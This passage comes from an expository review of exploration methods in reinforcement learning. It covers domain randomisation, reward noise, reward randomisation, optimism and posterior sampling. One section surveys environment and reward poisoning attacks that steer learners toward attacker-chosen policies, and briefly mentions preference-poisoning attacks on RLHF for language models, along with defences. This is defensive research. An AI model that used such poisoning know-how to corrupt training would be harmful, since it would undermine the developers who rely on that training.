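| Miner | 8.4 | 9.6 | 0.7 |

In Miner, EDE scored only 1.1 on the levels it had trained on, compared with 11.7 for PPO. It never learned the game, so better exploration could not help it on new levels. Backgrounds and enemy positions can also change between levels, along with the dynamics.

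### Exploring first, then learning

More exploration can also do harm. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) added random moves to the stored experience from which a DQN agent learned. The agent did slightly better in new layouts, but its estimates of the value of its actions became less accurate because it had seen more situations without seeing the results of playing well from them.

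The proposed remedy, Explore-Go, has the agent begin each training episode by exploring for a random number of steps, ignoring the task. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it has ended up. The main agent learns only from this second part, so it practises from unusual positions but still learns what each position is worth by trying to solve the task from there as well as it can.

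A small example shows how this could help in places the agent has never seen. Four training mazes have the same cross shape, with the goal in the centre, but each has a different background colour and starting arm. An agent that follows only the best routes can learn to choose its move by the colour alone. PPO agents solved all four mazes perfectly but failed when the background turned white. Agents that used Explore-Go did much better on the white background, because they had seen every colour in every arm during training and so the colour did not predict the right move.

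The main experiment used a grid of four rooms in which the positions of the doorways varied between layouts, changing where a given move led. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 others whose combination of doorways and goal never occurred in training. Explore-Go improved the test scores of both DQN and PPO over 20 runs. With PPO, it did so even though the agents performed worse on the training layouts.

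Weltevrede and colleagues also tested the part of EDE that keeps an agent exploring throughout training. An agent trained this way tried a larger share of the possible moves than the Explore-Go agent, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse in new layouts. The researchers note that they have not fully separated the effect of accuracy from that of coverage. The pattern still fits the Indoor-Training Effect, where noise gave agents wider experience but may have impaired what they learned from it.

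### Training in many worlds at once

Engineers often change the dynamics on purpose during training. In domain randomisation, a simulator draws new values for properties such as friction, weight or motor delay before each episode, and a single policy is trained to work across all of them. Nobody knows the exact friction of a real robot's joints, but if it lies within the range used in training, the policy may work on the real robot as it did in simulation.

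Josh Tobin and colleagues helped to popularise the method in 2017 by varying the appearance of simulated scenes so that a vision system trained on them would work on real ones. OpenAI extended the method to simulated physics, and in 2019 presented a robot hand that had trained in simulation and could manipulate a real Rubik's Cube. The training program automatically widened the ranges of variation as the hand improved.

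The choice of range can determine what the agent learns. On the nine-square grid, the short route scored 6 points and the long route 4 when the floor was dry, but 1.7 and 3.0 when it was slippery. Suppose the robot trains on both floors and cannot tell which it is on.

| Share of training on the slippery floor | Short route | Long route | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3.85 | 3.5 | short route |
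| Two thirds | 3.1 | 3.3 | long route |

When trained on an even mixture of dry and slippery floors, the robot still learns the route that works worst on slippery ones. With a larger share of slippery floors, it becomes more cautious and scores 2 points less than it could on dry ones. If it could recognise the floor, it would choose the right route each time and average 4.5 points on the even mixture. Designers therefore often give such agents a memory, so they can infer from their first few moves which kind of environment they are in.

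By this definition, the noisy games in the Indoor-Training experiment were also a form of domain randomisation, since each had a new transition table. They were an unpromising form because the random jumps had no pattern that an agent could recognise and adapt to. A slippery joint, by contrast, stays slippery for the whole episode and calls for a different way of moving.

Designers can also have a program generate whole training environments and match them to the agent's ability. POET, an early system from 2019, evolved obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that had to cross them, and the courses grew harder as the walkers improved. Prioritized level replay, from 2020, picks the generated levels on which the agent seems to have the most left to learn. In Jiang and colleagues' results, it beat ordinary PPO on unseen levels in 14 of the 16 Procgen games, though often by a small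 margin.

Choosing levels this way can skew an agent's training. *DRED* (2024) compares adaptive selection with picking levels at random and finds no improvement on unseen levels in 3 of the 16 games. In those games the agents also did worse on the training levels as a whole. In one of them, Miner, the skewed selection held back scores on unseen levels even when the researchers added more training levels. The agents did as well as expected on the mixture of levels they practised, but that mixture no longer matched the one in the test.

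### When changing the dynamics helps

The timing of the change seems to matter. In Bono's thesis, agents on one PacMan layout kept improving in the noisy tests as they practised the ordinary game, even after their scores in the ordinary game had stopped rising. A deep network that Bono first trained for 500 rounds with noise learned the ordinary game more slowly, though it eventually reached the same level. Both results favour training on the ordinary game before adding noise, but the second comes from a single type of network on small grids.

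A change can also be too small to alter the route a robot learns. On the nine-square grid, the long route becomes better only when more than about 12 percent of sideways moves slip. Below that, a robot trained on the slippery floor will at best learn the route it would have taken anyway, and will need more runs to learn it. If the change is so large that most moves lead somewhere random, no route is much better than another.

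An agent can adapt during a run only if it can detect the change. In the four-room layouts, it can see where the doorways are, but a change in how things move is harder to notice. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid world in which the obstacles are stationary at first but later move one square at every step. An agent that saw only the obstacles' current positions and had no memory could not tell a moving obstacle from a stationary one. It might still get through if its old policy happened to keep well clear of them.

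A change to the dynamics is most useful if it takes the agent to states that it will need later and would not otherwise reach. Noise can do this for an agent that explores poorly, which may be why the noise-trained agents did better on one PacMan layout. An agent that explores well may reach the same states without noise. Bono and colleagues tested only random exploration, and Jiang and colleagues trained their agents only on a calm grid, so neither experiment shows whether a directed explorer would benefit from training with noise.

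## Experiments that alter the reward, at random or as an attack

Whether random noise in an agent's rewards can change its best policy depends on how long each random number lasts. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.5, and an experimenter adds random numbers with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. If the experimenter draws a new number at every pull, the average rewards are still 1 and 0.5, so the first lever is still better. If the experimenter instead draws one number per lever at the start and keeps it, the rewards themselves change, and the second lever becomes the better choice in 36 percent of cases.

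An agent that has pulled each lever only once can't tell these cases apart. With more pulls, they diverge:

| Pulls of each lever | Chance that the second lever looks better, fresh noise | Same chance, fixed random map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 10 | 13% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 36% |

Fresh noise mostly affects an agent whose estimates are still poor, whereas a fixed map can change its behaviour permanently. But some learners never average the noise out completely. For example, an agent that keeps pulling both levers, and always moves its estimate for a lever 5 percent of the way towards the latest reward, would continue to rank them wrongly about 1 percent of the time.

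### Noise that fades

Adding noise to the reward can be useful even when it leaves the best policy unchanged, because many agents never get near that policy. A robot that has never reached its goal has received a reward of zero for everything it has tried, so it has little reason to try anything else. Noise makes some of its actions look better than they are, so the robot does more of them.

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, turn this into a method. The agent learns from

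$$R'(s) = R(s) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $R(s)$ is the true reward and $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise, shrinks in a straight line:

$$\sigma(t) = \max\{0,\ \sigma_{\max} - (\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min})\,t/T\}$$

By default, $\sigma$ starts at 1 and reaches 0 after 30 percent of training, so the agent trains on the true reward from then on.

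The researchers added the noise to PPO and to SAC (soft actor-critic), a maximum-entropy method that already rewards varied actions. They used nine simulated tasks: three walking or standing robots, an arm that pushes, slides or lifts a block, and a hand that turns a block, an egg or a pen. Each task had a sparse version, which pays 1 for meeting the goal and 0 otherwise, and a dense version, which pays for progress. These are some of the final scores:

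| Task | SAC | SAC with noise | PPO | PPO with noise | Best novelty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes block, sparse | 0.00 | 75.64 | 0.00 | 40.33 | 78.02 |
| Arm slides block, sparse | 0.00 | 15.32 | 0.11 | 17.76 | 17.35 |
| Hand turns egg, sparse | 0.58 | 74.17 | 0.87 | 79.26 | 84.45 |
| Cheetah robot runs, dense | 291.41 | 583.34 | 297.67 | 487.31 | 502.23 |
| Hand turns block, dense | 55.96 | 80.03 | 64.58 | 81.97 | 95.67 |

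Both algorithms did better with noise in all 18 settings, and the gains were largest where the unmodified agent had learned almost nothing. But the better of the two noisy agents beat the best of three novelty methods in only 6 of the 18 settings. Compared with RND alone, noisy SAC did better in 9. The noisy agents also tended to learn more slowly than the agents with novelty bonuses, although noise takes much less computation than RND, which maintains two extra networks. Ma and colleagues suggest that noise performs almost as well as novelty bonuses because nearly every state is new early in training, which makes a novelty bonus close to random at that stage.

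Higher scores don't prove that the agents explored more, so the researchers also tracked where a simulated car went in MountainCar. The car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to climb out. It gets a reward of 1 at the top and a small penalty for using force. Plain SAC learned to use no force. Noisy SAC covered more of the valley, found the top and learned to reach it, as did two of the three novelty methods. This is better evidence than the scores, because the car found the top and kept reaching it after the noise had gone.

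I would be more cautious about the small differences between methods, because Ma and colleagues ran five random seeds and list a spread of 0.00 for many of the final scores, which makes it hard to tell a small lead from luck. On the sparse sliding task, noisy PPO scored 5.04, 17.76 and 9.69 with starting noise variances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, although they describe the method as insensitive to the amount of noise.

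The SAC version also reuses noise. SAC learns by replaying a store of past moves, and this version stores a random number with each move and applies it, scaled down, at every replay. That is closer to a random reward map over the agent's memories, which then fades, than to fresh noise. The published pseudocode also has a step that would replace negative numbers with zero during the fade, so the noise would start as a bonus averaging 0.4. This is probably a notation error, because after the fade the same step would turn those negative numbers into ever larger bonuses.

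### A proof that doesn't hold

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that reward noise must widen exploration. They argue that noisier rewards make the network's outputs more varied, which leads to more varied policies and therefore more varied paths.

The argument about network outputs concerns one gradient step, a small adjustment of the network's weights towards its training targets. The argument is right that, for a small step, adding noise to the targets increases the variance of the outputs but leaves their average over the noise unchanged. The researchers add that the increase accumulates over training, but it needn't do so indefinitely. For the lever agent that moves 5 percent of the way to each new reward, the variance of an estimate levels off at about 0.026.

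"Variance" here means how much the outputs differ from one input to another. In the proof, the agent's choice in a state depends only on the differences between the values of its actions there. Adding 100 to the value of every action in one state makes the outputs vary much more between states without changing any choice. More varied values therefore don't have to produce a more varied policy, which is a problem for the next step of the proof.

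The last step is a lemma about two rules that each map a state to the next state. If the second rule's outputs have the higher variance, the lemma has it that paths made by following the second rule vary more too. A small counterexample is enough to refute this. Take five rooms numbered 0 to 4:

- Rule A leads from rooms 0 and 1 to room 1, and from rooms 2, 3 and 4 to room 2.
- Rule B leads from room 1 to room 0, from room 2 to room 3, and from rooms 0, 3 and 4 to room 4.

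Across the five rooms, the destinations have a variance of 0.24 under rule A and 2.4 under rule B. In the next case, half the runs start in room 1 and half in room 2.

| | Rooms occupied, rule A | Variance | Rooms occupied, rule B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 1 and 2 | 0.25 |
| After one move | 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0 and 3 | 2.25 |
| After every later move | 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 4 only | 0 |

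Rule B sends the runs far apart for one move and then brings them all to the same room. Over ten moves, the variances add up to 2.75 for rule A and 2.5 for rule B, and the gap keeps growing after that. The published proof does not account for this because it assumes at every step that the second rule's states are more spread out, which is what it was meant to show.

Noise may still widen exploration in practice, as it did for the car in the valley. Whether it does depends on the task, so it has to be measured rather than inferred from the proof.

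### Bonuses at random moments

A novelty bonus also disturbs the reward, so it might help partly for the same reason as noise. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (Aenugu, 2020) examined this using bonuses unrelated to novelty. In a set of Atari games, the agent received a random bonus between 0 and 0.1 on about half of all steps.

PPO agents with the bonus beat ordinary PPO in 23 of 47 games, and agents using another algorithm, ACKTR, did better with the bonus in 16 of 33. That makes 39 wins out of 80, when a bonus with no effect would be expected to win about 40. Some changes were large, in both directions. With PPO, the Frostbite score rose from 314 to 1,065 and the Kangaroo score fell from 9,929 to 207. Among the games with positive scores, four scores more than doubled and four fell by more than half. I don't think these results support a general benefit,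 though the bonus may well have helped in particular games.

These bonuses were also never negative, so they rewarded an agent for staying alive. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, they averaged 0.025 a step, and with the discount factor of 0.99 an endless stream of them is worth 2.5. PPO agents on Atari usually learn from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so 2.5 is a real incentive to survive. An agent that got better at a game may have learned to avoid dying without exploring more widely.

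Aenugu didn't compare the random bonuses with novelty bonuses and calls this a major limitation. The study compared structured and random exploration only by altering the policy instead of the reward, on one pole-balancing task with sparse rewards. One version favoured actions the agent had rarely tried, and the other favoured actions at random. Both beat the baseline, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Aenugu recommends testing every structured method against a random version of itself, which seems like good advice. The later experiments by Ma and colleagues come closer to such a test. The best novelty method usually performed best there, so recognising novelty seems to provide a benefit that disturbance alone doesn't.

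### Training in the wrong game

A fixed random map of the rewards can be useful because it changes the best policy. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) used such maps in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* to find strategies that agents miss when they train only on the real game.

Their simplest example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, they get 4 each, and if both choose the hare, they get 1 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose the hare gets 3 and the other loses 10. The stag is the better choice only if the partner chooses it with a probability above 11/12, or about 92 percent. Agents that start training with random inclinations rarely choose the stag that often, so they usually learn to hunt hares. Tang and colleagues prove that ordinary training finds the better outcome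 at most 16 percent of the time with these payoffs, and at most 2 percent of the time if the loss is 100.

Reward randomisation draws new payoffs between −1 and 1 for the stag hunt, trains a pair of agents from scratch on the resulting game, and then tests them in the original game. Hunting the stag is attractive in many of the random games. With $N$ random games, the chance that at least one pair learns to hunt the stag is at least $1 - 0.6^N$, however large the loss for hunting it alone in the original game.

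| Attempts | Restarting the real game (loss of 100) | Random payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 2% | at least 40% |
| 5 | at most 9% | at least 92% |
| 10 | at most 18% | at least 99% |

For larger games, the researchers keep the events that the reward depends on and randomise how much each is worth. They train a separate policy for each version, pick the one that scores best in the real game, and train it further there. In Monster-Hunt, played on a grid of 25 squares, an apple is worth 2, catching the monster together is worth 5 to each agent, and an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Some agents trained in a version where apples were worth nothing and meeting the monster alone earned 2. Many of them learned to stand together in a corner and wait for it. With further training in the real game, the method reliably produced agents that met up and then went after the monster together. It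 beat all six rival methods, including one with a count-based novelty bonus.

The researchers also tried a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, in which each player's cells grow by eating smaller ones, including the other player's. In a setting with no penalty for being eaten, agents with an RND bonus scored 3.2, and the best of an equally large group trained on the real rewards scored 3.3. The best policy from an altered game scored 6.0, which rose to 8.9 with further training in the real game. Its two players hunted together and took turns letting each other eat part of their mass. In the standard setting, the gain over the group trained on real rewards was much smaller, from 3.8 to 4.3.

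This is the closest example so far to a successful exploration bubble. A changed situation produced behaviour that the real game had not, the researchers checked that behaviour against the real rewards, and the agents kept it. It still differs from the original idea in two important ways. Tang's agents learned throughout, so their policies didn't stay fixed, and the researchers chose what to randomise. In Agar.io that included how much the players shared their rewards, which gave the agents a strong hint that cooperation might be worth trying.

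Giving each map its own policy also mattered. Tang and colleagues report that a single policy trained across all the maps tended to collapse into one strategy.

### Choosing the change on purpose

An attacker can also alter the reward map to make a learner adopt a particular target policy. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who changes the rewards or the transition dynamics during training until the target policy is the best one by some margin. The learner's algorithm, working normally, then finds that policy.

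In the nine-square grid, an attacker can change which route the robot learns by slightly altering the reward for one move. On a dry floor, the short route earns 6 points and the long route 4. If the attacker takes 2.1 points off the move from B2 to C2, just past the pit, the short route earns only 3.9, so a robot that learns well will learn the long one. It then never makes the altered move, so the attacker has no more rewards to change.

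The same fine in a random place would usually do nothing. The robot can move in four directions from each of seven squares, so there are 28 places to put the fine, and only two would make the robot leave the short route. A chosen change works because it falls exactly where two routes compete. Adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of 2.1 to the reward for every move would disturb far more rewards and still leave the short route best. The noise would make the robot's early choices more varied without pushing them towards any particular route.

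Rakhsha and colleagues prove limits on how much an attacker must change an environment to make an agent adopt a target policy. The amount depends mainly on how much worse that policy was to begin with. Changing rewards always works, but changing transitions alone sometimes fails, because sending an agent to a different state has little effect if the states are worth about the same. Changing both can require less total change than changing either alone. The results assume that the attacker knows the whole environment, and the simulations had only four and nine states, so they don't show how easily an attacker could steer a large agent in an unfamiliar world.

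In these simulations, the better learner followed the attacker's target policy more closely. One agent used an algorithm guaranteed to make mistakes less often over time, and it also departed from the target policy less and less often. Another used Q-learning with a small, constant rate of random moves, and its departures levelled off without disappearing. Because the attacker decides which policy is best, a guarantee of learning the best policy does not protect the agent.

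The same mathematics describes teaching if the person making the changes has good intentions. An earlier version, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), contrasts poisoning with reward shaping, in which a designer alters rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy.

### How a learner's exploration changes the damage

An attacker who only wants the agent to fail doesn't need a target policy. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, trained agents on 50 random 20-by-20 grids where the only rewards were goals worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An adversary sometimes reversed the sign of the reward when the agent reached a goal. The researchers varied how often this happened and how the agent explored.

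In the first set of experiments, the agents kept a constant level of exploration and the attacks began after 1,000 episodes. When the adversary reversed 30 percent of the goal rewards, every agent got much worse within a few episodes. ε-greedy agents that made few random moves then partly recovered, while an agent that made none lost its policy. Agents that made many random moves did badly under attack, though they had not been doing well before it either. When the adversary reversed more than about 40 percent of the goal rewards, every learned policy failed.

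That failure comes too early to be explained by the change in average reward. If the adversary reverses a share $p$ of the rewards, a goal with reward $r$ yields $r(1 - 2p)$ on average. At 40 percent, a goal with reward 1 still yields 0.2, while the agent gets nothing elsewhere. The average rewards of all the goals shrink by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same until the share reaches one half. An agent that averaged its rewards over many trials would therefore keep going to the goal.

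These agents moved their estimates 12.5 percent of the way towards each new result. With 30 percent of rewards reversed, the estimate for stepping onto a goal worth 1 hovers around 0.4, and three reversals in a row take it to about −0.06. Wandering earns 0, so the agent then avoids the goal and stops collecting the true rewards that would correct its mistake. A little exploration probably helped because an occasional random step onto the goal gives the agent another chance to learn what it is worth. The effect of several reversals in a row also fits the researchers' finding that consecutive false rewards did the most harm.

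The performance of softmax agents, which use the same choice rule as the Boltzmann agents in the PacMan experiments, fell just as sharply and didn't recover. Majadas and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of tuning the temperature, which sets how random the choices are. Shrinking rewards may be another reason. For an agent next to a goal worth 1, stepping onto the goal is worth 1, while stepping away and coming back is worth about 0.90. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with only these two options steps onto the goal 73 percent of the time. If the attack shrinks both values to 40 percent of their size, that falls to 60 percent. An ε-greedy agent's choices depend only on which value is higher, so shrinking all the values equally doesn't change them.

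The most robust agents started with only random moves and reduced them steadily to none over 5,000 episodes. Even when the attacks began at the start of training, these agents did almost as well as unattacked ones as long as the adversary reversed fewer than 30 percent of the rewards. Between 30 and 40 percent, they got worse late in training, as their random moves became rare. At 50 percent and above, they performed poorly throughout training.

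### Worlds that resist, and learners that can be trained to

Some tasks are hard to poison whatever the learner does. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) identify which ones, assuming that rewards and transitions are linear functions of a set of features. They call a task vulnerable if an attacker can get the learner to follow a target policy almost always, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In a robust task, the attacker has to keep making substantial changes to the rewards.

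As a simplified example of this resistance, suppose a robot can push with no force, half force or full force, and its learning method fits a straight line to the relation between force and reward. An attacker can't make it prefer half force by altering rewards, because the middle of a straight line is never higher than both ends. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this kind of geometric check into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve for a given task and target policy.

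They tested the predictions on three simulated control tasks, with targets such as making a two-legged cheetah robot run backwards. A network first learned a set of features for the task. Different training runs produced different features, so the same task could come out as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The researchers collected 100 cases of each kind per task:

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: learner adopted the target | Predicted robust: learner did not adopt it |
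|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were good, but about one attack in ten succeeded where the theory predicted failure. The researchers caution that the guarantee applies to the linear version of the task and may not carry over to the original. Still, two agents with the same learning rule can respond differently to the same attack on the same task because they have learned to represent the task differently.

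Another defence is to train the learner under attack, a form of domain randomisation in which an adversary chooses the variations. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, did this with a transformer that infers the best action from a record of past actions and rewards, without changing its weights. They trained it alongside a population of attackers that learned to falsify the rewards in that record. In bandit problems with a learned attacker, the transformer did much better than standard algorithms, including some designed to withstand corrupted rewards. The approach also worked against attackers that adapted to it and in tasks with several states.

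Attackers can also corrupt stored data before training begins. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an attack that makes the good strategies in a dataset look poor and the poor ones look good. Two other papers deal with the human preference judgments that developers use to train language models. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) is about corrupting those judgments, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) is about protecting training when an attacker has swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

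Choosing at random can protect an agent from a corrupted reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers agents whose sensors sometimes report a high reward when the true one is low. An agent that maximises the reported reward will seek out those errors. Suppose nine options have a reported and true reward of 0.9, while a tenth has a reported reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A maximiser takes the tenth every time and gets a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random among the ten gets 0.81 on average, without learning which report was false. Everitt and colleagues show that randomising in this way limits the damage only under certain assumptions, and in this example it depends on most of the high reports being accurate.

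## Experiments that alter the agent's own model

An agent tends to correct a false belief that something is good, but it can hold a false belief that something is bad forever. Suppose the robot on the nine-square grid wrongly believes that there is a second prize at A3. It goes to A3, finds nothing, then continues to the real prize and scores 4 instead of 6. It loses those 2 points only once. If the robot instead wrongly believes that there is a pit at B2, it takes the long route and also scores 4. Because it never visits B2, it never discovers its mistake and loses 2 points on every run.

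Designers can use this asymmetry to make an agent explore by giving it a model that is too optimistic. Constant and colleagues also altered their agents' models, but they added uncertainty at random, regardless of what the agents had seen. The methods below distort the model most where the agent has the least evidence, and the distortion shrinks as the agent collects more.

### Treating the unknown as good

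The purest case is an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, designed for an agent that knows the highest possible reward but nothing else about its world. It works like this:

1. Start with a model in which every action in every state pays the highest reward and leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest reward for ever.
2. Work out the best plan in this model and follow it.
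3. The first time the agent tries an action in a state, replace the invented reward with the real one. After enough tries, replace the invented destination with the observed frequencies.
4. Plan again.

The agent never has to decide whether to explore. When its plan leads to unfamiliar states, the agent learns something, which can happen only a limited number of times. If the plan that looks best stays among familiar states, it must be close to optimal, because the model is accurate there and overestimates the reward everywhere else. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent will very probably come close to the best average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

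Optimism can also lead the robot into harm. On a dry nine-square grid, where one try of each move is enough, it would fall into the pit twice, once from A1 and once from B2, because it learns about each move separately. Brafman and Tennenholtz think their results matter mainly for worlds where an agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out fatal mistakes. Their formula for "enough tries" is also extremely conservative. With nine states, a ten-step horizon, rewards of up to 1 and an error margin of 0.1, it requires about 47 billion tries of each action in each state.

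UCRL2, which Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in 2010, is optimistic in a more measured way. It keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and transition, and plans for the most favourable world within those ranges. If a move has worked 8 times out of 10, the plausible range might run from 50 to 100 percent, and the agent plans as if the move always worked. After 800 successes in 1,000 tries, the range would narrow to about 77 to 83 percent, and the agent would plan as if the move worked about 83 percent of the time, close to the observed rate.

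Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, object that separate ranges let the agent assume the best case for every move at once. If each of ten moves has an independent one-in-ten chance of being as good as hoped, all ten will be that good in only one world in ten billion. An agent that plans for that world will waste a lot of time.

### Drawing one world at random

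Their alternative is posterior sampling, which Malcolm Strens had brought to reinforcement learning in 2000. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one complete world from its beliefs, with more probable worlds drawn more often. It works out the best policy for that world, follows it until the episode ends, and then updates its beliefs. This is Thompson sampling, the algorithm from the coin game, applied to whole worlds.

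A robot whose model treats a dry floor and a slippery floor as equally likely would take the short route on half its runs and the long route on the rest. After five runs without a slide, it would take the long route on only about one run in ten. The robot acts on a false belief less often as evidence against that belief builds up.

Osband and colleagues compared the method with UCRL2 on RiverSwim, a chain of six states. Swimming left always works and earns a small reward at the left end. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the right end is much larger. They also used randomly generated tasks with ten states and five actions. These are the average losses over 10,000 steps, compared with the best policy:

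| Task | Posterior sampling | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, restarted every 20 steps | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no restarts | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random tasks, restarted every 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random tasks, no restarts | 7,300 | 113,000 |

The RiverSwim results are more convincing than those from the random tasks. The researchers drew the random tasks from the same distribution that the posterior sampling agent used as its starting beliefs, which gave it an advantage. UCRL2 also lost more than 5 points a step on those tasks, so the rewards must have gone outside the range of 0 to 1 that the analysis assumes, which may have hurt it. On RiverSwim, the starting beliefs did not match the task, and posterior sampling still lost 18 to 34 times less than UCRL2.

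The advantage probably comes from how UCRL2 implements optimism. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that sampling can match the guarantees of optimistic algorithms in a wide range of settings, and finds no gap in how much data the two need. For the most general of those settings, no algorithm of either kind was known to run in reasonable time.

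### Twenty correct steps in a row

The deep-sea problem is the clearest example of why a hopeful or sampled model helps so much. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through it in detail. A boat starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. At each step it drops one row and moves left or right. The agent steers with two buttons and has to learn which one means "right" in each square, because this varies. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold treasure, with a reward of $1$, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$. Each step to the right along the diagonal gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, and steps to the left give $0$.

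The boat reaches the chest only if it goes right at every step. With 20 rows, an agent that presses buttons at random does this once in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, episodes. Once an ε-greedy agent has learned that going right is penalized, it goes right only by chance. If it makes one random move in ten, it goes right on 5 percent of steps and reaches the chest about once in $10^{26}$ episodes.

An agent that maximises its expected reward never goes, because the treasure and the bomb cancel out and the trip itself reduces its reward. A curious agent that looks only one step ahead also stops going once it knows the buttons in the first square, because pressing "right" there teaches it nothing new. The agent needs what Osband and colleagues call "deep exploration", a willingness to make moves that teach it nothing themselves but lead to a place where it can learn.

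An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure, because nothing has ruled that out. Where it knows which button moves it right, it presses that button, and elsewhere it guesses. After a wrong guess it can't reach the chest in that episode, but it knows the button for that square from then on. It opens the chest after about 11 episodes on average, and about 20 at worst. In half of its episodes a sampling agent believes the chest holds treasure, and in the other half it believes the chest holds a bomb, so it needs about twice as many episodes.

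| How the agent explores | Episodes needed with 20 rows |
|---|---|
| Maximises expected reward | never learns |
| Seeks information one step ahead | never learns |
| Random buttons | about 1,000,000 |
| Optimistic model | up to about 20 |
| Sampled model | up to about 40 on average |

The sampling agent has to keep the same sample for the whole episode so that it acts on one guess, which may be false, for long enough to test it. Suppose it already knows what all the buttons do but draws a new world at every step. At each square, it has a 50% chance of drawing a world with the treasure, and it turns left the first time it draws one with the bomb. To reach the chest, it needs to draw the treasure 20 times in a row, which brings its success rate back to about one episode in a million.

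These figures follow from the rules of the problem. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment with neural networks on grids of 10 to 50 rows, for 10,000 episodes each. Their version always has treasure in the chest, but the agent doesn't know that. In 10,000 episodes, random button presses would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it on a 20-row grid and practically none on a 50-row grid. Two standard agents, DQN and A2C, failed as the grid grew. Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value estimates on different resamplings of its experience and follows one of them for each episode, handled large grids as well as small ones.

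Bootstrapped DQN doesn't draw a whole world, only an estimate of what each action is worth. The 2017 study describes a related shortcut, in which the agent adds random numbers to the rewards it remembers and then fits its value estimate to the altered record. With $n$ memories of an action, the noise left in the estimate has a variance of

$$\frac{v}{n + v/\lambda}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the added noise and $\lambda$ is the variance of the agent's initial uncertainty. If both are 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for an untried action and 0.1 after 99 tries. This resembles the reward noise that Ma and colleagues used, but theirs faded on a timetable. Here the noise fades action by action, as the agent learns about each one, and it stays large wherever the agent hasn't been.

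Sampling several noisy estimates and using the most favourable one makes an agent optimistic. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) reports that this method behaved like an optimistic algorithm on a deep-sea grid with 10 rows.

The theory is a poor guide to how large the distortion should be. *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2021) tested three algorithms, one optimistic and two based on noise, on grids with 25 and 30 rows, but only after dividing the bonuses from the proofs by 70,000. An agent that overestimates the reward in every direction has no reason to prefer one, and with the full bonuses none of the three algorithms learned anything even with 5 rows, where pressing random buttons would find the chest about once in 32 episodes.

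### Letting the planner choose its luck

Robots don't have a short list of states, so nobody can keep a separate range for each one. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, found a practical way to be optimistic with a model that a neural network has learned. For any state and action, the model gives a prediction $\mu$ of the next state and a measure $\sigma$ of how unsure it is because data are short. The planner then uses

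$$s_{n+1} = \mu(s_n, a_n) + \beta\,\sigma(s_n, a_n)\,\eta_n, \qquad -1 \le \eta_n \le 1$$

This description leaves out ordinary noise. The agent chooses $\eta$ as if it were an extra set of controls alongside the robot's real motors, with no penalty for using them. In effect, it picks the outcome it rates best among those still consistent with the data. The robot carries out only the real action, and the control over $\eta$ is hallucinated.

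Suppose a robot has ten pushes to move a box 12 metres. Its model predicts 1 metre per push, but the data allow anything from 0.8 to 1.2. An ordinary planner predicts that the box will stop at 10 metres, so the robot doesn't try. The hallucinating planner assumes every push will move the box 1.2 metres, so the robot starts pushing. If each push really moves the box 1 metre, the range soon narrows to about 0.98 to 1.02. Even the top of that range is too low to reach 12 metres, so the robot gives up based on what it has measured.

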